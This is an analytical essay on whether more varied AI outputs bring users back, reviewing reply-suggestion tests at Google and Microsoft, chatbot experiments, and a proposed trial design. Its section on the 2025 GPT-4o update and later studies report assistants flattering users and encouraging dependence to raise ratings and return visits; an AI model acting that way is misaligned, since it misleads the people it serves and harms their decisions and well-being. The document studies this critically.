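Unlike a feed, which arranges items made by other people, an assistant writes its own text. Its developers can add variety to a menu of short texts the user picks from, or to successive replies in the conversation. Google and Microsoft tested varied menus years ago and counted clicks. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has since tested one in a chatbot and counted both clicks and how often people came back. Few experiments have varied the conversation, and fewer still have measured whether people came back.

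### Suggested replies at Google and Microsoft

Google's Smart Reply put three short answers under an email, and the user could pick one with a tap. Kannan, Kurach and colleagues (2016), in *Smart Reply*, describe the first version, which helped to write 10% of the replies people sent from Google's Inbox app on their phones. A language model ranked possible answers one at a time, so for the message "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?" its ten best answers were ten ways of saying yes. Google added two rules:

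- Software and human raters had sorted the possible answers into groups with the same purpose, such as thanking or declining. The system went down the ranking and skipped any answer whose group was already on the list.
- If the first two suggestions included a yes and none of the first three was a no, the system searched again among negative answers only and put the best one in third place. It had a matching rule for messages that drew only negative answers.

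For the meeting, the user then saw "Sure, I'll be there", "Yes, I can" and "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow". The first two mean nearly the same thing, so the first rule evidently used narrow groups. In this example, the second rule provided the real choice.

When Google switched the rules off and showed the three top-ranked answers, the click-through rate fell by roughly 7.5%. People send only one reply, so they need only one good suggestion, and in that case a mixed page does better in the earlier two-topic calculation. Kannan and colleagues also point out that the third position, which usually held the different answer, drew 20% of all taps. This is weaker evidence, because a third way of saying yes would have drawn some taps too. If the rules affected only taps on the third suggestion, the whole loss of about 7.5 taps per 100 came from there, so a redundant third suggestion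 would have drawn about 12.5 taps where a different one drew 20.

Kannan and colleagues give no sample size, test length or margin of error for the 7.5%. They measured clicks, not whether users came back, and few people would leave their email service because of three reply buttons. Google later replaced the model that ranked the replies but kept a separate step that makes them differ, according to *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017).

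Microsoft ran a more informative test on Skype, its messaging service, reported in *Diversifying Reply Suggestions using a Matching-Conditional Variational Autoencoder* (Deb, Bailey and Shokouhi, 2019). The original system already removed near-copies such as "Thanks!" and "Thanks." by comparing words, but human raters still found at least two suggestions with the same meaning for 31.7% of test messages.

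The old system turned a message into a list of numbers and looked for stored replies with similar numbers. The new one adds random numbers to the message before it predicts what a fitting reply would look like. It repeats this 300 times, each time giving a vote to the closest of 15 candidate replies, and shows the three replies with the most votes. A reply that fits a less common reading of the message can win some of these votes, so it may be shown. With this method, 19.9% of messages had duplicate suggestions, and the rate of wrong suggestions rose only slightly, from 7.8% to 8.0%.

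Microsoft then tried the new method on 10% of Skype users for two weeks. The share of suggestions that people clicked rose by 4.71%, which is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0003). The gain came almost entirely from the lower positions:

| Position of the suggestion | Change in click rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| First | +1.01% | 0.56 |
| Second | +10.32% | 0.0001 |
| Third | +6.71% | 0.019 |

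If the new system had become better at guessing the right reply, the first suggestion should have gained clicks as well. This makes the Skype result better evidence for the effect of variety itself than most of the feed tests, where engineers changed the ranking and the mix together. Deb and colleagues report similar gains in the web version of Outlook, Microsoft's email service. Microsoft moved all Skype users to the new method. Deb and colleagues, too, measured clicks and not whether users came back.

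They also tried a cruder way to add variety, which was to add a strong similarity penalty to the old system. This cut duplicates to 13.3% of messages but raised the rate of wrong suggestions from 7.8% to 13.6%. Those figures come from the raters, not a live test.

### Conversation starters in a chatbot

In *IceBreaker for Conversational Agents* (2026), Zheng, Wu and colleagues at ByteDance tested a system that suggests questions to chatbot users. The test ran for more than a month on a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. About 20% of the people who open the chatbot leave without starting a conversation. IceBreaker shows users a short list of questions they might ask, based on summaries of their past conversations.

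To train it, the team had a language model write many possible questions for each user and combined them into lists. They scored each list on how likely the user was to tap a question and keep talking afterwards, and added a bonus for how different the questions were from one another. They then used DPO, a preference-tuning method, to train the model to favour the best list over lists that were as varied but less useful, as useful but more repetitive, or worse on both counts.

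The researchers compared this with simpler ways of producing the questions. In the table, the variety score comes from tests before launch, and the other rows show the change from the product's existing questions. The abstract gives the gains as percentages, but the results table gives them per thousand, so the rise in active days is 0.18%, not 1.84%.

| | Prompting only | Fine-tuned on examples | Ordinary preference tuning added | IceBreaker |
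|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety in meaning (higher is more varied) | 6.23 | 5.59 | 2.37 | 5.28 |
| Click-through rate | −1.6% | +0.7% | +5.6% | +9.4% |
| Conversations started | −0.02% | −0.01% | +0.07% | +0.13% |
| Days on which users were active | 0.00% | +0.02% | +0.12% | +0.18% |

Ordinary preference tuning more than halved the variety of the lists, much as it narrows some models' answers, but clicks still rose by 5.6%. A sceptic would expect this increase, since the model had learned what people tap. IceBreaker recovered nearly all of the lost variety and did best on clicks and retention. Its gain in active days was statistically significant, unlike the gain from ordinary preference tuning.

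IceBreaker differs from the previous version in more than the variety bonus, though. It also learned from a model's predictions of each user's behaviour, including how many sessions would follow, and the team repeated the training in rounds with fresh examples. Any of these changes could account for the extra gain. To isolate the effect of the bonus, the team would need to compare IceBreaker with an otherwise identical system that had no bonus. The test was also of the menu on the opening screen, and the answers people got after they tapped a question were no more varied than before.

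A test on the shopping app Taobao found a larger gain in retention but is weaker evidence about variety. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a language model that writes suggested searches for the app's home page. Over thirty days, orders that came from the suggestions rose by 10.31% and seven-day retention by 3.73%. Almost 40% of the narrow product categories the model suggested came from no other part of the system. But the suggestions also matched people's wishes better, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of variety. The retention gain is many times those at YouTube or Kuaishou, so it probably refers to people returning to the suggestions, not to Taobao as a whole.

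### Three chatbots taking turns at random

The best-known experiment on conversation comes from Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with AI companions for entertainment. In *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the company tested a chatbot made of three models with 6 to 13 billion parameters each, small for the time. The system picked one of the three at random to write each reply, and that model saw the whole conversation, including what the other two had written.

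Chai randomly assigned new users to the blend, one of the three models alone, or OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5, and followed them for 30 days. Lu and colleagues give the group size as at least 10,000 in one place and 5,000 in another, and the day of the main comparison as the 20th in the text and the 30th in a caption.

They measured retention on each day *k* after joining, and engagement as the share of a group that was chatting at a given time. For each measure, they divided a group's figure by that of the group with Pygmalion, one of the three small models, and fitted a line to the ratio:

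$$\log(\text{ratio}) = a + b \log k$$

Here $a$ is the advantage at the start and $b$ is how fast it grows. Pygmalion scores zero throughout because it is the baseline.

| | Chai's own model | Vicuna | Blend of the three | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention, growth ($b$) | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Engagement, start ($a$) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| Engagement, growth ($b$) | 0.3 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
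| Computing per reply (Pygmalion = 1) | 1.0 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 29.2 |

The blend scored 0.2 on initial retention, Chai's own model 0.1 and Vicuna −0.4. Vicuna lost users early but retained the rest best. The blend beat GPT-3.5 on every measure in the table with about a twentieth of the computation.

These numbers can't be taken literally. With natural logarithms, the formula and the blend's values of 0.2 and 0.5 give a day-30 retention ratio of $e^{0.2 + 0.5 \times 3.4}$, or 6.7 times the baseline. With base-10 logarithms, the ratio is higher still. According to the same table, Vicuna's retention would overtake the blend's within about a month, while Lu and colleagues estimate about a year. The figures may be on some other scale. They can be used to rank the chatbots but not to calculate how many more users stayed, and they come without margins of error.

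Still, the blend was far more engaging than any of its three models, so taking turns did more than average their engagement. Lu and colleagues credit more "captivating and diverse responses", but they did not measure how diverse the replies were. Each model may also have contributed a different skill, or got the conversation going again when another had got stuck. Giving one group a single model that samples its replies more freely, with quality held steady, would come closer to isolating the effect of variety.

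The comparison with GPT-3.5 probably also overstates the blend's quality. Chai had fine-tuned the three small models on conversations and used a reward model to choose among their replies, but it could access GPT-3.5 only through OpenAI's API. Chai was also reporting on its own product. People open a companion app to be entertained, so a change of voice between messages could amuse them but annoy someone drafting a contract.

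### Tests of less repetitive conversation

The most direct test of whether varied output affects users' return predates large language models. Twenty-four people aged 55 to 75 talked, up to once a day, with an animated exercise counsellor on their home computers. In one version, the counsellor used the same words in the same order every time, in front of the same background. In the other, the software chose at random among five conversation structures, several wordings for each line and five backgrounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person a starting version and, after two to five months, switched everyone still taking part to the other version for 126 days.

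People were significantly more likely to talk to the counsellor on a given day, and to express a strong wish to continue, with the varied version. But they walked fewer steps, even though the counsellor's purpose was to get them to walk. The researchers suggest that identical feedback may build habits better, or that people took a more entertaining counsellor less seriously.

This is a rare randomised experiment that both changed variety and measured return use, but it was very small. Three people dropped out of each group in the first stage, far too few to compare dropout rates. Participants also earned a dollar for every day they talked, an incentive to come back that ChatGPT's users don't have. The experiment can't separate the effect of new wording from that of new scenery.

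More recent studies use language models but ask people what they would do. Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, studied conversations in which people sought emotional support. They sorted supporters' tactics into ten types, such as giving advice, asking a question or validating a feeling, and computed the chance that a tactic used in one reply reappears in the next. It was 0.27 for human supporters and 0.50 to 0.56 for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. A standard measure of similarity in meaning showed practically no difference between the humans and the models, so a platform relying on it would have missed the repetition.

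In 69 of these chats, people whose AI repeated its tactics more were less willing to talk to it again (a correlation of −0.287, p = 0.017). Repetition was associated with about 8% of the variation in willingness. Willingness doesn't show whether people actually came back, and the correlation doesn't establish that repetition made them less willing. Someone whose problem is hard to help with may get the same advice three times and leave discouraged by both the problem and the repetition.

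Zhan and colleagues then trained two small models with a reward for switching tactics, which counted only when the reply was also supportive. Repetition fell by 26.3% in the larger model, and empathy scores rose by an average of 25.3% over the untrained models. Rewarding varied wording did not meaningfully change tactics. An AI judge scored replies to 50 recorded conversations, so this part of the study also did not measure whether users came back.

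*Seeing the Hivemind* (2026) reports a study of 16 people who regularly use AI for creative tasks. For a story, an explanation and a brainstorm, they compared ordinary answers with answers from a system that steers away from the most predictable ones. Fourteen were willing to use the strongest version of the system for at least one task, against eight for the ordinary model. The p-value for that difference is between 0.03 and 0.11, depending on whether none, one or two of the participants would use only the ordinary model. Half of the participants later picked the strongest version as one they would most want for creative projects, but by then the researchers had explained how the system detects consensus, which may have made the ordinary answers look worse.

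*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) measures creative results rather than satisfaction. It studies aggregate diversity, meaning how varied a group's work is, when some members use AI. Its main experiments mix work that people did alone with work they did with AI. In an added experiment, people generating hypotheses could choose whether to accept help from GPT-5.4. The group's work was about as varied as in the mixtures with the same rate of AI use, so differences between people who accepted help and those who refused it did not noticeably change the result.

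None of these three 2026 studies measured retention. Of the recent tests, IceBreaker's comes closest to measuring whether varied text brings users back, but it varied the questions offered to users rather than the answers.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Neither this account nor the longer one that followed discusses how varied the answers were, so the episode bears on the choice of measures but is no evidence for or against variety.

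OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training rewards an answer according to several signals, such as whether it is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked good alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

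An invented example shows how a change of weights can do this. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 1 point higher than a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 1.5 points higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the candid answer wins 0.8 to 0.3. If each signal has half, the flattering answer wins 0.75 to 0.5, and training makes it more common.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran an A/B test with a small number of users, measuring thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers and patterns of use. The results favoured the update. The company's standard evaluations also looked good, but none of the evaluations it used for launch decisions measured flattery. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI trusted the users' signals over the testers and later called that the wrong decision.

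Those signals included daily return. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports, citing four employees who spoke to The New York Times, that people in the test who had the flattering version were also more likely to come back to ChatGPT daily. So a team that ignored the thumbs ratings and judged by daily return would have launched the same update. Bing's bug had raised use by frustrating people, whereas people apparently came back to ChatGPT because they enjoyed the flattery. The harm came from what the model told them, such as encouragement for impulsive decisions.

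OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight and to let people choose among several default personalities. In the second account, it added that it would test for flattery before each launch and hold a model back because of its behaviour even if the A/B results were good. Getting users to return remained a goal. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT sent employees a memo setting a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

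## Does this evidence justify more varied assistant outputs?

A company that wants more daily users may see a repetitive assistant as it would see a narrow feed, and reach for the same remedy. The argument has four steps:

1. Ratings of an assistant's answers resemble clicks, because both record an immediate reaction.
2. Clicks undervalue variety.
3. Variety brings people back.
4. So tuning on ratings makes assistants too uniform, and developers should make their output more varied.

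The first three steps are each partly true. The fourth also assumes that "variety" means the same thing for an assistant as for a feed, and that coming back is good for the user.

### How far the steps hold

Ratings share the main weakness of clicks, which is that first reactions fade. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activations to make five versions, from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and liked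 the cold ones more than they had at first. Anyone who trained a model on first-day ratings would have overestimated how much people wanted warmth. But the trial changed warmth and not variety, so it supports only the claim that early ratings can mislead, not that assistants should give more varied outputs.

Ratings can also rise while use falls. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how Meta trained a social chatbot for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger over 15 rounds. In the twelfth, the reward model scored the new version's replies higher 70.7% of the time, yet people used the chatbot less. The team has since treated a win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

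Ratings have one advantage over clicks, since a person rates an answer after reading it but clicks on a video before watching it. They also have a drawback that clicks lack. On a feed, similar videos compete on the same page, so a platform can learn from clicks that the second cycling video did worse than predicted. Preference tuning scores answers one at a time and maximises the average score

$$\sum_y p(y)\,R(y)$$

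where $p(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ and $R(y)$ its reward. The average can never exceed the reward of the best single answer, so a model that always gives that answer scores at least as well as one that varies. Only the penalty for straying from the starting model preserves any spread. Even raters who love variety can't reward it this way, because variety belongs to a set of answers and they score only one.

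The second step holds for some feeds but not others. Clicks misled Pinterest's engineers at first, but YouTube's varied home page and the varied reply menus at Google and Skype gained clicks or engagement early. For assistants, the complaint that ratings favour typical text has some support, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds that even a perfect reward model would reproduce that preference. It also reports that outputs can be more varied than the texts they should resemble, depending on the model and the task, and that further fine-tuning can correct both too little and too much variety.

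Calling assistant outputs too uniform requires a standard of comparison, which is often missing. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the *Artificial Hivemind* study collected no answers from people. Fifty people asked to write a metaphor about time might also mention a river quite often.

Sameness comes from the example answers used in training as well as from ratings. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's recurring stories about a lighthouse and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. In the Olmo models, training on example answers removed more variety than preference tuning did. Changing the ratings alone would fix only part of the problem.

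The third step is the weakest. On feeds, variety increased return visits only slightly, and mostly when it suited the person. For assistants, the best result concerns a menu of opening questions. In a seven-week trial of a nutrition chatbot, *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) compared a basic version with one whose messages a language model rephrased. Use fell in every group, and rephrasing made no notable difference. However, rewording the same content adds little variety, and it is the only kind of variety that tuned models have kept.

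### Four things "varied output" can mean

A developer who wants a more varied assistant could change four things, and the recommender experiments are much more relevant to some of them than to others.

| Kind of variety | Recommender results that bear on it | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Several options in one reply | Varied pages at YouTube and Pinterest, reply menus at Google and Skype | People can skip a video at a glance, but extra options take time to read |
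| Different replies to the same request | No direct counterpart | Someone who asks once sees one reply |
| Variety over one user's months of use | Satiation, MovieLens, YouTube's test of visit purposes | The user, not the system, chooses the topic |
| Variety across users | Aggregate diversity at Spotify and Netflix | Users never see one another's replies |

#### Several options in one reply

Tuned models already provide some variety within a single answer. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue that much of the variety that seems to vanish in tuning has moved there. They distinguish distributional pluralism, in which repeated samples give different views, from Overton pluralism, in which one reply covers the range of reasonable views.

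Lake and colleagues compared the 7-billion-parameter base and chat versions of Llama 2 on 434 controversial questions (such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark) and 50 open-ended requests, collecting five answers to each. On the controversial questions, the average overlap in vocabulary between answers rose from 0.17 in the base model to 0.36 in the chat model, where 1 would mean identical vocabulary. The chat model's answers were also about eleven times as long. GPT-4 sorted the answers by whether they said yes, no or both. Most of the base model's answers took one side, while the chat model answered "both" much more often.

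The researchers then checked whether tuning had removed useful content. When a base-model answer to an open-ended request contained something the chat model's answer lacked, the base-model answer was usually unhelpful. So a person who asked the base model five times and threw away the bad answers would learn roughly what a single chat-model answer contains.

If this held everywhere, the argument for diversifying would be much weaker. Lake and colleagues limit their claim to two sets of English questions and models of up to 7 billion parameters, and their measures rely on shared words and GPT-4's judgement. Karouzos and colleagues studied newer models and conclude that Lake and colleagues and their critics are each partly right, in proportions that vary by task. A real narrowing among correct answers accounted for 57 to 64% of the lost variety in school mathematics and 38% in one programming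 test. The Think models lost 78% of their variety on a set of contested topics, the kind of question on which Lake and colleagues saw different views combined in one reply.

Both results can be true, because Karouzos and colleagues compare answers with one another. On such a measure, a model that always presents both sides looks as uniform as one that always takes the same side. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that they can detect narrowing but can't tell which perspectives have disappeared.

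Combining varied material into one answer works for information but much less well for creative work, since nobody can merge five short stories into one good one. A model can still offer several options. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models for a metaphor about time, 132 of the 750 answers offered more than one, and five of the 15 models produced most of these. Most of the variety came from these answers. Across all the answers there were about 6.2 effectively different comparisons, but among the 617 that committed to one metaphor there were only 1.9, and 85% used a river.

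#### Different replies to the same request

An ordinary user sees variety between answers to the same question only by asking it again. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) argues that tuned models lack this variety even when they can describe the correct distribution. Such a model might state that each face of a die comes up a sixth of the time, then "roll" the same number in almost every new conversation.

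Software that draws many answers and takes the most common one has more to gain from varied answers. On school mathematics problems, voting among 16 answers raised the accuracy of Karouzos and colleagues' base model by 24 points from 56%, and that of the finished Think model by 0.4 points from 93%. The base model gave more varied answers but was still behind after the vote. Sameness did more damage on questions that invite a common misconception, where voting made every model worse because its answers tended to agree on the misconception.

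None of this is about whether people return. Exploration is a closer parallel, because a developer whose model always gives the same answer to a question collects no ratings of the alternatives.

#### Variety over months, and across users

Variety over one person's months of use is closest to what the feed experiments tested, and satiation gives a reason to expect a benefit. A feed can use its record of what someone watched yesterday to avoid repeating it, while an assistant without memory draws from the same narrow distribution in each new conversation. But memory alone may not help much. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues gave some people's chatbot access to their earlier conversations, and this had no effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful they found it.

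Experiments on return visits could not justify giving different users different answers, because a person who gets the same answer as a million others has no way to notice. The case for this variety has to rest on fairness to minorities or on the culture that people share.

Some arithmetic supports that case. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. A standard reward model scores A higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If the two answers start out equally likely and the penalty for straying from the starting model is β = 1, the tuned model gives A 60% of the time, matching the raters. At β = 0.1, the ratio of 1.5 becomes 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the model gives A 98% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves a general version of this result. It proposes splitting the penalty into two parts that developers can set separately, one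 rewarding varied outputs and one keeping the model close to its starting point.

Sometimes the better remedy for sameness across users is to adapt to each user. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) describes a model trained with reinforcement learning to ask people what kind of help they wanted. The model asked eight user profiles the same three questions in the same order, although their preferences were quite different and they included an instrument maker, a doctor and a student. Varying the questions at random would not necessarily have made them right for each user.

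### When the argument works and when it fails

The argument for variety works best for someone who often makes open-ended requests to the same assistant. Suppose a person asks for a short story every evening. Raters give a dragon story 8 points and three other plots 7.5 points each, and each repeat of a plot is worth a point less to this reader than the time before. Four dragon stories are then worth 8 + 7 + 6 + 5 = 26 points, while one of each plot is worth 8 + 7.5 + 7.5 + 7.5 = 30.5. But a rater who compares two stories on a single evening prefers the dragon every time, and a model trained on such ratings learns to favor it too. The tuned Olmo models fit this pattern, since a judge who compared stories one at a time preferred theirs, even though they wrote only two or three kinds.

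Opponents can answer that most use of assistants doesn't look like this. A feed has to predict what someone wants, whereas a person who types a question has mostly said it. In the earlier example of a page with two slots, when the chance that the user wanted topic A was 0.6, a mixed page pleased 50% of users and two A items pleased 45%. If that chance is 0.95, two A items please 71% and the mixed page still pleases 50%. Most replies also fill only one slot, which is best used for the most likely answer. And many questions have a right answer, which a varied assistant would give less often.

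It is hard to tell how much assistant use is open-ended. In a study of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, Chatterji and colleagues classified 28.8% of use as practical guidance, 24.4% as seeking information and 23.9% as writing. Guidance and writing requests can have several good answers, but these categories also include requests to fix a sentence or explain a setting, which leave little room for variation.

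Supporters of more varied outputs can fairly reply that even if an assistant gives one answer at a time, thirty answers in a month form a slate that nobody arranges. This argument holds only if the requests are similar enough for the user to notice repetition. Someone who asks about a tax form, then a recipe, then a rash already gets variety from the questions.

The problem of right answers has a practical solution, which is to vary only where variety is useful. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, sort requests into eight types and define useful variety for each:

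- "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" has one right answer, so useful variety is zero.
- "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has many, and useful variety means different countries.
- A mathematics problem can have different methods but only one result.
- A riddle can differ in theme, tone and form, and advice on a gift can reflect different views.

In a small study, 22 people judged whether pairs of answers differed in a meaningful way. AI judges that used the eight types had correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 with the majority view, compared with 0.78 for a standard embedding measure and 0.63 for a count of different words. Jain and colleagues then had the model classify each request and add an instruction about what should vary. This increased variety in the open-ended types but not in factual answers. They warn that a general instruction to be diverse could lead a model to misrepresent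 historical events.

Users can also ask an assistant for something different, which is hard to do on a feed. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that prompts can raise variety without new training, because the rarer answers already turn up by default. Karouzos and colleagues think changes at the time of use are not enough on their own, but they tested a different remedy. They switched off the Think models' reasoning, which lowered accuracy and did not restore variety. If prompts are enough, developers could leave the default alone and add a button that asks for another kind of answer, though people would have to suspect that better alternatives exist before they pressed it.

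### Whether coming back is good for the user

The argument so far has treated return visits as the goal. This is doubtful for an assistant, because someone who comes back may be satisfied, dependent or still stuck.

In the most direct test, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. They enforced this by blocking more than thirty services. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations, a small effect, and the gap was 0.16 two weeks after the study. The two-week group also saw more people in person, and some wrote that they had asked friends or colleagues things they would normally have asked the assistant. General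 well-being and working time didn't change significantly.

Everyone in the study had agreed to stop using AI in exchange for $40 a week, which probably excluded the people who depend on it most. Only 442 of the 625 answered the follow-up survey. The effect was also unrelated to how many minutes a day people had used AI, though it was larger for those who had held an account longer. The study still shows that a useful product people return to every day can make them a little lonelier.

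In the trial of warm and cold chatbots, people who talked to the warm versions liked them less each week but grew sadder at the thought of parting. They also became more interested in AI companionship in the future. Four weeks of warm chat brought no measurable gain in emotional or social health over cold chat. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who get a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one additional person comes to want the chatbot more while liking it less. A company that judged its chatbot by return visits would count that person as a success.

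Ratings and return use can also both favor the worse model, as they did before the GPT-4o withdrawal. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with either a flattering or a more candid model. The flattered group felt more in the right and was 10% less willing to repair the relationship, yet rated the answers 9% higher and was more willing to use the model again.

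Field data fit this picture but can't show cause. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations in which Claude, Anthropic's assistant, risked distorting someone's beliefs, values or choices. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Users gave moderate and severe cases more thumbs-up than average, but approval fell below average when the transcript showed that the person had already acted on the assistant's value judgement or script, often with regret. People can therefore rate this kind of response well at first and poorly after acting on it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after a romantic message, the rest of a conversation was more than twice as long on average. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained companionship with AI to lower well-being through less contact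 with people, although lonely people may also seek out AI companions.

Other evidence on dependence is more reassuring. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies, which concluded that people form meaningful bonds with chatbots but that the studies do not show true attachment or addiction. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, about fifty people felt no more dependent on AI after repeated friendly chats than after keeping a journal.

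Some products can only help people who come back. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) makes this case for Ash, a mental-health chatbot whose heavier users improved more on a depression questionnaire, though people who felt better may simply have kept using it. Ash's developers also try to raise return directly. *SAGE* (2026) describes a system that rewrites the chatbot's instructions and tests each version for about 48 hours. After eight rounds, the measured gains in next-day return added up to 29.4%, which the paper calls inflated because choosing the best-scoring version each round favors lucky results. Separate data suggested a gain of 13.7%. If return were the only goal, this would be a more reliable way to increase it than adding variety.

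None of these studies changed how varied the answers were. They are relevant to the fourth step because a more varied assistant might hold people's attention without helping them. This happened with the exercise counsellor, whose users talked to it more and walked less.

### An experiment that would test the claim

Nobody has run a long randomised test that changes the variety of an assistant's answers and then measures both return and benefit. Such a test would assign regular users of one assistant to these groups:

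- **Usual:** the assistant as it is.
- **Reworded:** the same content in fresh words, to show whether new phrasing alone has an effect.
- **Options:** two, three or five distinct options in each reply.
- **Wider draws:** one answer per reply, from a broader distribution, at three strengths. The split penalty described above is one way to set them.
- **Rotation:** one answer per reply from the same pool as the wider draws, but skipping plots, structures and advice that this user received in the past day, week or month.

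The last three groups each need three strengths because the gain may peak at a moderate strength, as it did in YouTube's test and for warmth in the trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues. That makes eleven groups in all.

The key comparison is between rotation and wider draws. Both draw on the same pool, so their individual answers should be about equally good, and the main difference is how often a user sees the same thing twice. Few feed experiments separated variety from relevance this cleanly.

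The changes would apply only to requests with several good answers, classified roughly as Jain and colleagues do. Factual requests would get the usual assistant in every group, and the researchers would count errors to check for unwanted variety. They would also record what each person asked for in the month before the test. If variety matters, its effect should be largest among people who had mostly made open-ended requests and close to zero among those who had mostly looked up facts.

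Raters who don't know which group an answer came from would score individual answers in the first week. These scores would be the equivalent of clicks. If the argument is right, rotation should score no higher than the usual assistant but lead to more return visits months later. If scores and return visits rank the groups in the same order, the ratings were an adequate measure.

The researchers would measure several outcomes besides whether people return. A week after a request, they could ask whether the answer had worked and whether the person would take the same advice again. To measure harm, they could use the established questionnaires on loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) and *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), along with Zhao and colleagues'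 measure of time spent with other people. To measure variety across users, they could compare how similar people's finished stories or essays are within each group. A version should count as better only if more people return and neither dependence nor loneliness rises.

Six months would be a reasonable length for the experiment. If half of an effect appears in the first month, as the platform experts estimated for feeds, and half of the remainder appears in each later month, about 98% would appear within six months. Everyone would then get the same assistant for a month or two, to show whether any difference lasts.

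The number of people a trial needs depends on the outcome it measures. If 60% of users are still active after six months, detecting a change of one percentage point takes about 38,000 people per group, or 420,000 in total, so only a large company could run the full design. Detecting a change of 0.1 standard deviations in loneliness takes about 1,600 people per group, even without adjusting for their earlier answers. A university could compare the usual assistant with one strength of rotation using 3,200 people, fewer than the 3,534 that Kirk, Davidson and colleagues recruited for their four-week trial and an accompanying single-conversation trial. The university would learn whether variety helps or harms users, but it would miss any effect on retention smaller than about five percentage points.
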